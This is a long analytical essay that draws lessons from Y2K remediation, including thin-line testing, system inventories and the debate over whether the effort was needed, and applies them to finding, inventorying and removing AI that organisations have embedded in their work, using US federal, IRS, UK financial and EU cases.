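The Department of Defense had too many systems to investigate one by one. It operated more than 1.5 million computers, 10,000 data networks and 28,000 information systems, according to Government Executive's *Y2K Clock is Ticking* (1999). Ranking the systems by importance helped less than it should have because the department labelled over 3,000 mission-critical. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, thought that asking "so what" about each would cut that number by a factor of ten or more.

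The department used "thin line" analysis, which starts from a mission and works back to the systems it depends on. A thin line is the smallest set of connected systems that can carry out one task. *Using the Lessons of Y2K to Improve Information Systems Architecture* (Brown, Fisher and colleagues, 2000) describes how the joint American and South Korean military command used the method in September 1999.

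The command first chose which tasks to test, starting from standing lists of the missions it had to be able to perform. The lists contained far more than it could test, so the planners set aside tasks that other commands had already tested on identical systems and asked staff from each part of the command to help narrow down the rest. They ended up with 15, in areas such as missile defence and returning artillery fire.

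They then traced the path of information in each task, from the person who sent it to the person who acted on it. In an invented example from Brown and colleagues, a South Korean army headquarters nominates a target, a targeting centre adds it to a prioritised list, and orders then go out to other units, including a ship.

Next they listed all 33 systems on the paths and every component the information passed through. No single person knew the complete arrangement, so staff often had to "walk" the line, following the information from one machine to the next and drawing a diagram as they went.

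The last step was to test each path from end to end. Operators sent realistic messages along it with the clocks set normally, to see how it usually performed. They then set every clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and sent the messages again. They did the same for 28 and 29 February 2000, because some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. At points along the way, staff saved a copy of what came through and checked that it was complete, accurate and on time. The full script had 253 steps and took three hours. They ran it ten times and collected 2,820 items to check.

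Each of the 33 systems already had its own Y2K certificate. The exercise still found date faults and operational problems unrelated to dates. Brown and colleagues do not say how many there were or how serious they were, but the result supports testing whole paths.

The nine-day test was also expensive. It involved over 200 people and, including planning, took 199 person-months and cost $6.61 million. That is about 13 person-months and $440,000 (nearly $900,000 in 2026 dollars) per task. Mapping the paths without testing them would have cost less.

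In all, the department reported running 36 operational evaluations like the one in Korea, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large-scale tests of how systems worked together, according to GAO. *Defense deems date code logistics test a success* (Murray, 1999) describes one test of military supply systems that took 11 months to prepare, occupied more than 1,000 people at 22 sites for five days and found only a few minor faults.

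Even this effort left gaps. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) examined the department's 263 mission-critical communications systems. The department had tested 77 and decided that 155 did not need testing, but had no test plans for the remaining 31. It later said that it had tested 14 of those and another nine did not process dates. GAO also found that, during a supply test, managers had no documents showing that the telephone and data networks at military bases were ready, although the supply system relied on them.

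Thin-line analysis could carry over to AI better than most Y2K methods, because choosing a task, tracing its path and listing the systems on it do not depend on dates. A bank could follow a loan application from the customer to the final decision and mark each point where a model sorts, scores or summarises it. The bank would learn nothing about the tasks it did not trace and, judging by the Korean exercise, it could trace only a few.

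### What happened to the inventories?

The inventories were useful straight away. Many organisations discovered duplicate systems that they could merge or switch off instead of repairing, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. These systems were easy to remove because another computer was already doing the work.

In 2000 several agencies told GAO that they valued their new lists. The Environmental Protection Agency could now see which of its offices owned which equipment and software. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used its map of connections for several other projects. The command in Korea went furthest. It made the thin-line method part of its regular military exercises and updated its diagrams as it went. Its systems changed constantly and its staff moved on quickly, so the diagrams would soon have been wrong without updates.

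These reports all date from the first year after the deadline, when the lists were still current. By September 2000 GAO was warning that the government had not sustained the central leadership that had driven the work. The Senate's special committee had disbanded in February. GAO wanted a chief information officer for the whole federal government, and a December 2002 law created a post with much the same duties. OMB opened the new office the following April, more than three years after the date change.

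It is unclear how many of the inventories lasted that long. The National Academies noted in a study of the Air Force's Y2K work that people had written a great deal about Y2K beforehand but surprisingly little afterwards, probably because so little had gone wrong.

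## What failed in 2000, and was the effort needed?

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and staff fixed most of the failures within days. From 28 December to 7 January, US federal agencies, states and industry bodies reported twice a day to a government coordination centre, marking each service green, yellow or red according to how much capacity it had lost. GAO told Congress later that month that the reporting system had generally worked. But it was designed to detect disruption, so a service could stay green if its computers kept running but produced wrong answers. Private companies did not have to report problems, and Koskinen said on 3 January that some were probably having glitches and not mentioning them.

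How long a failure lasted depended mainly on how people noticed it.

### Systems that stopped

One of the most serious American failures was at the Pentagon. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station stopped processing data from intelligence satellites, though the satellites still worked. Backup procedures covered the most urgent needs, and the station returned to full operation on 3 January. Thomas attributes the failure to a botched Y2K repair, which stopped all processing for two and a half hours and then left only a little data coming from five satellites for several days.

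A repair also caused trouble at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy nuclear site. Part of the software that tracks nuclear material began naming its files with four-digit years, while the program that transferred the files still expected two. Staff found the mismatch in a weekend test and moved the data on magnetic tape until they fixed it.

At eight American airports, the system that warns of wind shear (a sudden change in wind that can endanger aircraft near the ground) displayed an error and stopped. Staff took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes to restart it, depending on the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup, so severe weather during the outages could have disrupted flights. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and dispatched officers manually until technicians repaired the servers, by 19 January at the latest.

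In all these cases somebody knew at once that something was wrong. Agencies had also staffed their emergency centres for the weekend to respond to problems.

A sudden stop can still do damage. Thomas quotes an account of an aluminium plant whose control software calculated the days left in the year by subtracting the day's number from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the result was zero, which the programmers had not allowed for. The whole system shut down, and equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

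### The failures of 2020

Windowing, a repair that infers the century from a cut-off year, led to another round of failures. O'Gara (2020) cites New Scientist's estimate that 80 percent of the computers fixed in 1999 used it. According to a programmer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*, one common version had its cut-off at 20, so systems repaired this way went back to 1920 on 1 January 2020.

On 1 January 2020, thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight, and its developers issued a fix within 24 hours. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes a New Scientist report of both cases. The report also mentions that Splunk, a program that looks for errors in computer systems, was found to be vulnerable in November 2019.

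New York's roughly 14,000 parking meters stopped taking credit cards. The city's transport department, quoted on Slashdot, said the payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the supplier had never updated. Crews had to reconfigure the meters individually. In the meantime, drivers could fall back on coins or a phone app.

Some of these failures may not have been old Y2K repairs expiring. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) points out that the meters failed on 2 January, a day later than a windowing fault would suggest. Splunk was founded in 2003 and the game came out in 2019, so neither product can contain a repair made in 1999, although their programmers may have copied the technique. If windowing was as common as New Scientist estimated, the small number of known failures suggests that most owners had replaced their windowed systems by 2020 or had chosen a later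 cut-off.

### Impossible dates and double charges

Some computers kept running but produced obviously wrong dates. According to GAO, by mid-February 2000, 45 of the contractors that handled Medicare claims had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Most came from doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors could reject these claims because neither year was a possible treatment date. One contractor corrected about 11,000 of them until the agency that ran Medicare told it to stop changing claims without the providers' agreement.

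Customers caught some errors too. A video shop in New York State billed one of them $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years.

Duplicate card charges were harder to spot, because each was for a real purchase at the right price. Over 7,000 small merchants had not installed an upgrade to their card-processing software, which the supplier said it had told them about in February 1999. Their systems produced over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The card companies reported the problem to regulators on 6 January and refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded. By 26 January, two major card companies said they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates.

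### Five months in Sheffield

The most harmful failure on record lasted nearly five months. The immunology laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, used a program to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Chozos, in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, reconstructs the failure from the official inquiry. The program started with the mother's age, since the risk rises with age, and then adjusted the estimate using blood tests. Because the definitive test carried a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 200, doctors offered it only to women whose estimated risk was above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300.

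From January 2000, the program used for Down's syndrome tests got the mothers' ages wrong, but each risk it calculated was still believable on its own. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reported the case of a 32-year-old woman whose result was 1 in 570, when the correct figure was 1 in 150.

A nurse at another hospital became suspicious within two weeks because she was seeing too few high-risk results. She contacted the laboratory at least three times in January. Once, she reported a low-risk result for an older woman, although women over 35 counted as high-risk by default. A member of the laboratory staff asked the colleague who had done the program's Y2K tests and was told everything was fine. The laboratory did not log the report. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, staff attributed the odd results to "a different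 mixture of women coming through".

In the spring a midwife at a different hospital raised the same concern, by phone and eventually in writing. In mid-May, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two dates of birth. When a technician did so, the risks stayed the same, though they should have changed. An audit confirmed that high-risk results were too rare at every hospital the laboratory served. Staff contacted one of the people who had written the program in 1988, and he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

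By then the laboratory had told 158 high-risk women, out of about 4,000 tested, that their risk was low. Chozos counts two births of children with Down's syndrome and two late abortions as a result, while The Independent reported four births and two abortions. The laboratory found the fault when the affected women were still 18 to 35 weeks pregnant, so it can't have come to light, as Thomas says, through a health visitor noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

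The laboratory's Y2K tests probably delayed the discovery, because they gave staff a reason to dismiss the nurse. The people who noticed the problem worked outside the laboratory and knew from experience roughly how many high-risk results to expect. Chozos describes a similar case, unrelated to Y2K, at a Florida hospital in 2003. A software fault there omitted 275 positive tests for sexually transmitted infections from reports over four months. When a similar fault occurred about two years later, the nurse who had raised the first alarm there noticed it within two weeks, because she was used to seeing two or three positives a week.

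Embedded AI is more likely to fail like the Sheffield program than like the wind-shear system. A language model that misreads a document usually still writes a fluent summary, and a model that scores loan applicants gives wrong scores in the same format as correct ones. AI errors may also be harder to detect than Sheffield's. The date fault consistently hid high-risk cases, so an experienced nurse could see that there were too few. If a model wrongly rejects some applicants and wrongly accepts about as many others, the totals look normal. Correcting such a model would also probably take longer than 37 minutes.

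An organisation may therefore not learn that it has a reason to remove AI until after the AI has caused harm. This also suggests that the staff most worth keeping are those who might notice a fault. A hospital that replaced the suspicious nurse with another program would lose its best chance of noticing the fault, along with part of its fallback capacity.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

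Because 2000 began with little disruption, people argued about whether Y2K remediation had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin made the main sceptical case in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepted that a few mission-critical systems needed repair in advance, particularly those that had to respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. For nearly everything else he favoured "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break. He thought most of the money was wasted.

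His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British Y2K organisation advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. None of these precautions proved necessary. Schools and small businesses that had ignored the problem also reopened in January with few difficulties.

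Quiggin also argued that the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting systems were handling dates in 2000. Gartner consultants expected 35 percent of failures to happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Because nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures.

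This is good evidence about accounting software but much weaker evidence about machines that depended on the actual date, because their clocks had not yet reached 2000. The satellite station and the wind-shear system both failed when the date changed, and a financial year that began earlier could not have tested them.

Quiggin's account of why organisations overspent is more convincing. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if that proved right, but would be heavily blamed, and perhaps sued, if it proved wrong. Paying for a full programme of repairs carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened the manager could credit the repairs. The same incentives make it hard to trust what officials said afterwards. Koskinen said the work had prevented massive disruption, according to the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), and the Senate Special Committee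 on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". They may have been right, but both were judging an effort they had helped to lead.

### The case that the work prevented a disaster

Thomas bases his defence on faults found before 2000. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When a Swedish utility set a nuclear plant's computer clocks forward in mid-1998, the computers shut down the reactor. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering. Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide could not process cards that expired in 2000.

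These examples prove that the fault could affect important equipment, but they don't show how much harm waiting would have done. That harm depends on how long each repair would have taken and how many other organisations would have wanted the same engineers in the same week. Sheffield could wait for its programmer because few other people needed him that day. Thomas considered the risk of simultaneous failures the most serious part of the problem, and it is a real weakness of fix on failure.

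Thomas also lists failures that reportedly occurred despite the work, including 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The reactor claim needs caution because GAO knew of no Y2K error during the changeover that had interrupted energy supplies, telecommunications or water in the United States.

Defenders of the effort have several explanations for why countries that did little came through unharmed. Suppliers corrected their products for all customers, including those who had never asked. Late starters used tools and test results that others had paid for. The International Y2K Cooperation Center made this argument in its final report, adding that the countries most reliant on technology could not safely wait and see. Poorer countries also had fewer computers controlling essential services. The center had mentioned the limited use of digital controls before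 the date change, when it forecast moderate effects, according to E-Commerce Times, so this explanation was not just invented afterwards as an excuse.

Quiggin thought it absurd to call Italy too backward to be at risk, and noted that countries with older computers should have had more two-digit dates. He also asked why Australia had not waited too, if late starters could borrow everyone else's work. One answer is that some countries had to start early or there would have been nothing to borrow, but that doesn't show that Australia had to be one of them.

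### Did the low spenders really spend so little?

The Cooperation Center tried to answer the sceptics with figures for 50 countries. It had no count of each country's computers, so it divided estimated Y2K spending in 1999 by the number of telephone lines. Thomas reproduces some of the results. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Sweden had the highest figure, at $318, and Bulgaria the lowest, at $2.

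Italy therefore spent half as much per line as the United States in 1999. Sweden's figure also counts against Quiggin's description of large-scale Y2K programmes as peculiar to English-speaking countries. But the United States had been spending heavily for years before Italy started. If Brown and Campbell's $100 billion total for the United States is right, it spent about $580 per line, six times Italy's 1999 figure. Overall, the United States probably spent between two and six times as much per line as Italy.

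Bulgaria is harder for the defenders to explain. The Cooperation Center argued that the real range of spending was much narrower than it appeared, yet even on its own index Sweden spent 159 times as much as Bulgaria. Cheaper repair tools can't account for much of that gap, since both figures are for 1999, when the tools were available to everyone. Bulgaria may well have had far fewer computers per telephone line than Sweden, but the index can't show this because it uses telephones to stand in for computers.

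It is also uncertain how much the low-spending countries suffered. American information about other countries came largely from embassies, which reported whether services such as power and telephones were working, and from those countries' own governments. Sceptics can safely say that there was no long national blackout, because it would have been impossible to hide, but they can be much less confident that systems did not produce wrong results. A laboratory in Italy or Bulgaria could have had the same fault as Sheffield's without anyone abroad hearing of it, or anyone in the laboratory noticing.

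### What happened where nobody made the repair?

Cases where the old system was still running, or had no replacement, are more informative than national averages. One example is the merchants with outdated card software. Another is Guam, which had not replaced the systems behind six welfare programmes, including food stamps and Medicaid, so its staff processed the cases by hand. Kazakhstan reported on 6 January that workers at a power station had been running one process by hand since the New Year because there was no money to replace the old systems.

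Unrepaired systems did cause trouble, so those who call Y2K a hoax are wrong. But the trouble was manageable, which supports Quiggin. The merchants could fix the fault quickly after it appeared only because the supplier had written the upgrade nearly a year earlier, which supports the defenders of the repair effort. Over 5,800 of the merchants had installed the upgrade by 19 January.

The Sheffield case shows a different weakness in fix on failure, which works only if somebody notices the failure. Quiggin would have repaired in advance only critical systems that had to be continuously available. A program that calculated screening results would probably not have qualified, since a laboratory can wait a day for them. But the laboratory had tested the program in advance and missed the fault, so preparation didn't protect the women either.

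The two sides are closer than they sound. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin notes that hardly anyone has changed their mind, but in the comments he agrees that systems relying critically on correct dates needed fixing. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat and that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. The two sides still disagree about the many ordinary systems that fall between date-critical systems and equipment with no clock.

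### What evidence would settle it?

A proper test would have compared similar organisations that had prepared differently. Investigators could have taken Italian and British banks that used the same software, counted their failures in the same way, and checked a random sample of records for wrong results. They would also have needed to know which banks were running versions their suppliers had already corrected. Otherwise they would have mistaken banks that had received a repair without asking for banks that had never needed one.

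Organisations could also have kept copies of their unrepaired programs and run them with the clocks set to 2000. They could then have recorded what each fault interrupted, how long it went unnoticed, and how long it took to fix. If Y2K remediation prevented a disaster, the copies should show many serious faults that strike together and take weeks to repair. If the threat was exaggerated, most faults should be trivial or quick to correct.

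Nobody seems to have done either study on a significant scale. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and according to Quiggin the only official account was a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. The most likely answer, on the existing evidence, is that early repair of major payment, safety and military systems was worthwhile, and that many other organisations could have waited for a supplier's upgrade. How much money waiting would have saved is unknown.

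### What each answer implies for reversibility

If the sceptics are right, organisations depended on their computers less than their inventories suggested. An inventory records which systems a department uses, but usually not how well the department could manage without them. Grenada's customs service was still waiting for a repaired system in January 2000 and called its manual backup "just as efficient". Toronto abandoned its bus schedule information system rather than repair it, a rare case of removal. A list of every place an organisation uses AI might exaggerate its dependence in the same way, and removing the AI would then be easier than the length of the list suggested.

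If defenders of the Y2K effort are right, the dependence was as tight as people feared, and years of preparation kept the failures small. Unwinding reliance on AI would then need similar preparation before anything had visibly gone wrong, whether AI was being replaced or simply removed. Organisations that started late could again borrow from those that started early, but only if enough had done so.

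Even the sceptical reading is only partly reassuring, because the manual work of January 2000 was mostly brief and the people doing it often still knew how. The power station in Kazakhstan, where each power unit had 250 devices to control, reported "certain difficulties" after less than a week of manual operation.

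## Where is AI embedded today, and does anyone have a list?

An organisation would have to find its AI before removing it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, has used AI since 2008 and still could not list all of it in 2025. Finding AI is hard partly because dependence on it comes in several layers, and a search that finds one layer can miss the others completely.

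### Five layers of dependence

AI that an organisation knowingly buys is the easiest to find, because there is a contract, a bill and somebody who signed for it. Eric Ueland, a senior official at OMB, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of large US agencies reported giving a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

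AI inside other products is less obvious. The IRS pays the company ID.me to check taxpayers' identities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the agency, reports that IRS officials did not know ID.me was using AI to do it. Vendors can also add AI after the purchase. Microsoft added AI summaries to Teams, its existing program for meetings and messages, so an office can acquire embedded AI without buying anything new.

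Staff also use AI without telling anyone. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had sometimes hidden it. Unrecorded use leaves no contract, and on a personal phone it leaves no trace on the employer's network either.

AI is also embedded in the software and documents it has written, which remain after the model is gone. By September 2025 the IRS had retired two AI tools that helped programmers modernise old code, but this would not have removed any code the tools had already helped to write. Such code runs without the model, though somebody still has to maintain it. In the 1990s, organisations struggled with programs whose authors had left without documenting them. An organisation whose programs came from a withdrawn model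 could have the same trouble, especially if its own programmers never studied the code.

The hardest layer to find is the skills and posts that people have given up because AI does the work. In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce could switch the agents off in an afternoon, but it could not hire and train 4,000 people that quickly. It might refill some of the posts by moving back staff it had reassigned. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace more labour and leave fewer opportunities to reverse course. Payroll records would show the missing posts, but not whether employees who kept their jobs can still do them unaided.

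### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses since an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget, which collected the Y2K progress reports, now combines the agencies' lists. The 2025 list, released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

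It is hard to tell how fast federal AI use is growing. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 percent, from 1,757 entries in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which makes the rise 69 percent. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of that smaller increase, because its list grew from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had started to include research projects in its list.

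The list also has large gaps. It leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that it also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Some agencies did start recording AI inside other products in 2025, when they first published separate lists of commercial AI, including features in Adobe programs and iPhones.

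For anyone planning to unwind dependence on AI, incomplete entries may be as much of a problem as missing ones. In most entries, the agency doesn't explain how the system was developed. Where agencies did explain, contractors had worked on about 63 percent of the systems, and on 72 percent of those in full use. Some agencies also don't give each use a permanent number, so Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025. If an entry disappears, an outsider often can't tell whether the agency removed the system or renamed it.

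About 9 percent of the entries describe AI that agencies have retired, but those retirements may not have reduced the agencies' dependence on AI. While the IRS was reconsidering its two code tools, the Treasury's chief information officer said he wanted to use a new commercial AI tool for the same kind of work. If he got it, the IRS replaced one AI product with another, much as most systems retired for Y2K seem to have been replaced by newer computers.

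Agencies must also label "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for an important decision or action. There were 445 in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those in use lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. In April 2026 agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses up to minimum safety standards or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their lists around that time, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of these changes may have been honest corrections, but an AI use that loses its label no longer has to meet the minimum standards. Reclassifying systems did little harm during Y2K because agencies repaired nearly all the non-critical ones too.

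### One agency's list under audit

The GAO audit shows that such a list can be unreliable even for the uses it includes. The IRS listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. In the 2025 list, 62 entries had at least one problem with their information. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth did not show whether the AI was active or still in development.

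Many entries arrived late. The IRS had started 43 of its AI projects before it published its first list in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a system to spot employees or other users who might misuse its computers, and that system did not appear on the list until June 2025, 31 months later. OMB's Y2K progress reports spanned the same length of time from first to last. The comparison is slightly unfair because the IRS delay is counted from the start of the project, not from when anyone began to rely on the system.

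The agency's criminal investigators left out several AI tools that gather online information for building cases. Officials there knew about the inventory but didn't think it applied to AI from contractors. They also worried about revealing investigative methods. The people keeping the list didn't know about AI that their colleagues were using, which is probably common in large organisations.

The IRS might have learned more from its existing contracts, but as of May 2025 it had not searched them. Its procurement officials said that a contract usually describes the result the agency wants and may never mention AI, though one official who had tried keyword searches thought they would work. The IRS also owned contract-management software with an AI search function, which GAO suggested it could use to look for AI in other contracts. An agency removing its AI would need to run that search before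 it removed the search tool.

Staff cuts made the list worse. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews because the team responsible had lost people, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a department. One research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full or part time, many of whom presumably knew where the AI was.

In an earlier audit of AI inventories for fiscal year 2022, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of the 20 agencies it examined. The IRS may still be unusually bad at keeping its inventory, and it is also unusual in having had auditors check it. Few private companies publish anything comparable, so it would be rash to assume their lists are better.

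### What financial regulators know about suppliers

Financial regulators are less interested in counting uses of AI than in how many firms rely on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which advises the G20 on risks to the financial system, found banks' reliance on a few critical AI companies "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because of limited data and a lack of transparency. Regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking the risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

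Britain has some of the better figures. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reported that three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. It also reported that only 24 percent of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and that 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

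About 100 firms assessed themselves in the survey, so the percentages are approximate. Firms are likely to overstate how well they understand their systems. The 24 percent is therefore worrying, because a bank that does not understand a supplier's model will struggle to specify a replacement, let alone hand the work back to staff.

Concentration also varies along the supply chain. In the 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers had 73 percent of the cloud business firms reported but only 44 percent of the models and 33 percent of the data, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. A bank might therefore switch models fairly easily but find that both run on the same company's computers. Its list would need to record the cloud supplier as well as the model to show this.

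### The EU database

The European Union plans a public database of high-risk AI systems under its AI Act, which regulates AI based on the harm it could do. High-risk systems include many for schools, law enforcement and managing workers. A company is supposed to register such a system before putting it on the market, but the database appears unlikely to open until the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

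The law is unclear, but companies may already have a legal duty to register high-risk AI systems in an EU database that has not opened. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI. The duty to register is in section 5, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats it as formally applicable since August 2026.

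Even once the database opens, it will be a poor guide to dependence. When the European Commission drafted the act, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on sale before 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The database will therefore tend to omit older systems, which have had the most time to become embedded.

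The EU database will also leave out AI used as a safety component in water, gas, heating, electricity or road traffic. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about registration, those systems belong in separate national databases. Public bodies have to register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies register only those they supply. The database could therefore show that a credit-scoring product is on the market without showing which banks use it. A regulator could still use that information to check products, but an unwinding would have to start with the banks that use them.

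### Bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI lists the models and data inside a product. Software companies already produce similar lists of ordinary code, so that customers can check whether a product contains a component with a known flaw. Two widely used formats for these lists now also cover AI models and datasets. CycloneDX added support for them in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

If ID.me had supplied such a list, the IRS would have known that it was buying AI. OMB has since told agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate, but in May 2025 the IRS was still waiting for the Treasury to explain how to apply the new rules. Disclosure also depends on suppliers being willing to answer in detail, and few of Cambridge University's suppliers were willing to do so during Y2K.

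A bill of materials also describes a product at only one moment. If the supplier hosts the product, it can change the model at any time, and the customer's list will be wrong until the supplier sends a new one. Suppliers cannot list the tasks that a customer's staff have stopped doing themselves.

### Searching for AI and searching for dates

Calls to a known AI model may be easier to find in a program than dates were. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s could give a date field any name, so Y2K tools had to infer which fields held dates from how the program used them. A program that calls an outside company's model normally contains a recognisable web address or the name of the company's software package, which a scanner can search for. The scanner will miss calls that pass through an intermediary, and it may miss a model that the organisation runs on its own machines under a private name.

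Scanning software cannot detect changes in how people work. Suppose a benefits officer used to read each applicant's whole file and now reads an AI summary. A scan can find the program that writes the summary, but not the fact that she has stopped opening the file, or the rule of thumb she used to apply when she read it. To learn about those, somebody would have to watch her work or ask her, and after a few years she might not remember.

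Y2K teams also knew what they were looking for, whereas the definition of AI keeps changing. In 2023, federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, a basic statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, but the 2024 guidance dropped that requirement. The IRS has deleted entries after deciding that they weren't AI. It has also disagreed with GAO about how to count uses. A model the IRS built to choose tax returns for research audits now also selects returns for ordinary audits in two other departments. The IRS lists this as one use, but GAO thought separate entries would be more accurate. Separate entries would also be more helpful for removal, because switching off the model would affect all three groups of audits.

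Lists of AI go out of date much faster too. Y2K agencies worked from a shrinking list of critical systems, and many banned changes unrelated to Y2K as the deadline approached. The federal AI list grew by at least 69 percent in one year. A list that ran a year behind would miss about two fifths of the uses if all of that growth were real, but the true share is lower because some of the growth only reflects better reporting, as NASA's figures show. Still, the IRS started 84 of its 126 active AI uses in the three years to June 2025, and it took a year or more to list some of them.

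An inventory could stay current if agencies recorded AI when they bought it or switched it on, instead of sending out a request once a year. This would work well for purchases, less well for features added by updates, and not at all for skills that people gradually lose.

### Billing and access records

Purchased AI, at least, would probably be much easier to list than Y2K code was, because it leaves billing records and two-digit years did not. Many organisations do not run large models themselves. Their programs send requests to a supplier, along with a key, a long password that identifies the customer's account. The supplier can record which account sent each request and which model answered it, and usually charges by the amount of text. An accounts department could draw up a first list from a few suppliers' invoices, and a network administrator could check it against traffic to those suppliers'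 servers. The same traffic records would also reveal some of the staff who use chatbots on office computers without permission.

AI use should be easier to trace than the embedded chips Y2K investigators had to find, because a handful of companies dominate the market. A government that wanted to know which hospitals relied on a particular model could ask the company that sells it, instead of writing to every hospital. It would probably need legal powers to get an answer, since customer records are confidential.

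An unwinding that relied on invoices would miss some uses of AI. If ID.me pays another company for a model, the bill goes to ID.me and the IRS never sees it, so somebody would have to follow the chain from one company's customers to the next. An organisation can also download a model that is good enough for a lot of routine work and run it on its own computers, in which case no supplier counts the requests.

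Purchased AI is easier to list because it comes from a few suppliers, but that concentration may also make it harder to give up. The Financial Stability Board warned that heavy reliance on a few suppliers creates vulnerabilities "if there are few alternatives available", according to Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*. If a thousand banks had to stop using the same model in the same month, they would all turn to the same few competitors, which might not have the computing capacity to serve them.

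Access records show little about how much an organisation depends on a model's answers. A supplier's log might show that a bank sent 40,000 loan applications to a model last month, but not whether staff read the results carefully or whether anyone at the bank could still assess an application without the model.

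## What happened when governments ordered a technology out?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Department staff had built Claude into intelligence analysis, planning and programming, so the removal was a rare test of how heavily a large organisation depends on embedded AI. The United States has also spent more than six years trying to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its telecom networks.

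### Seven months at the Pentagon

Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Its AI model Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that militaries use to analyze intelligence and target weapons.

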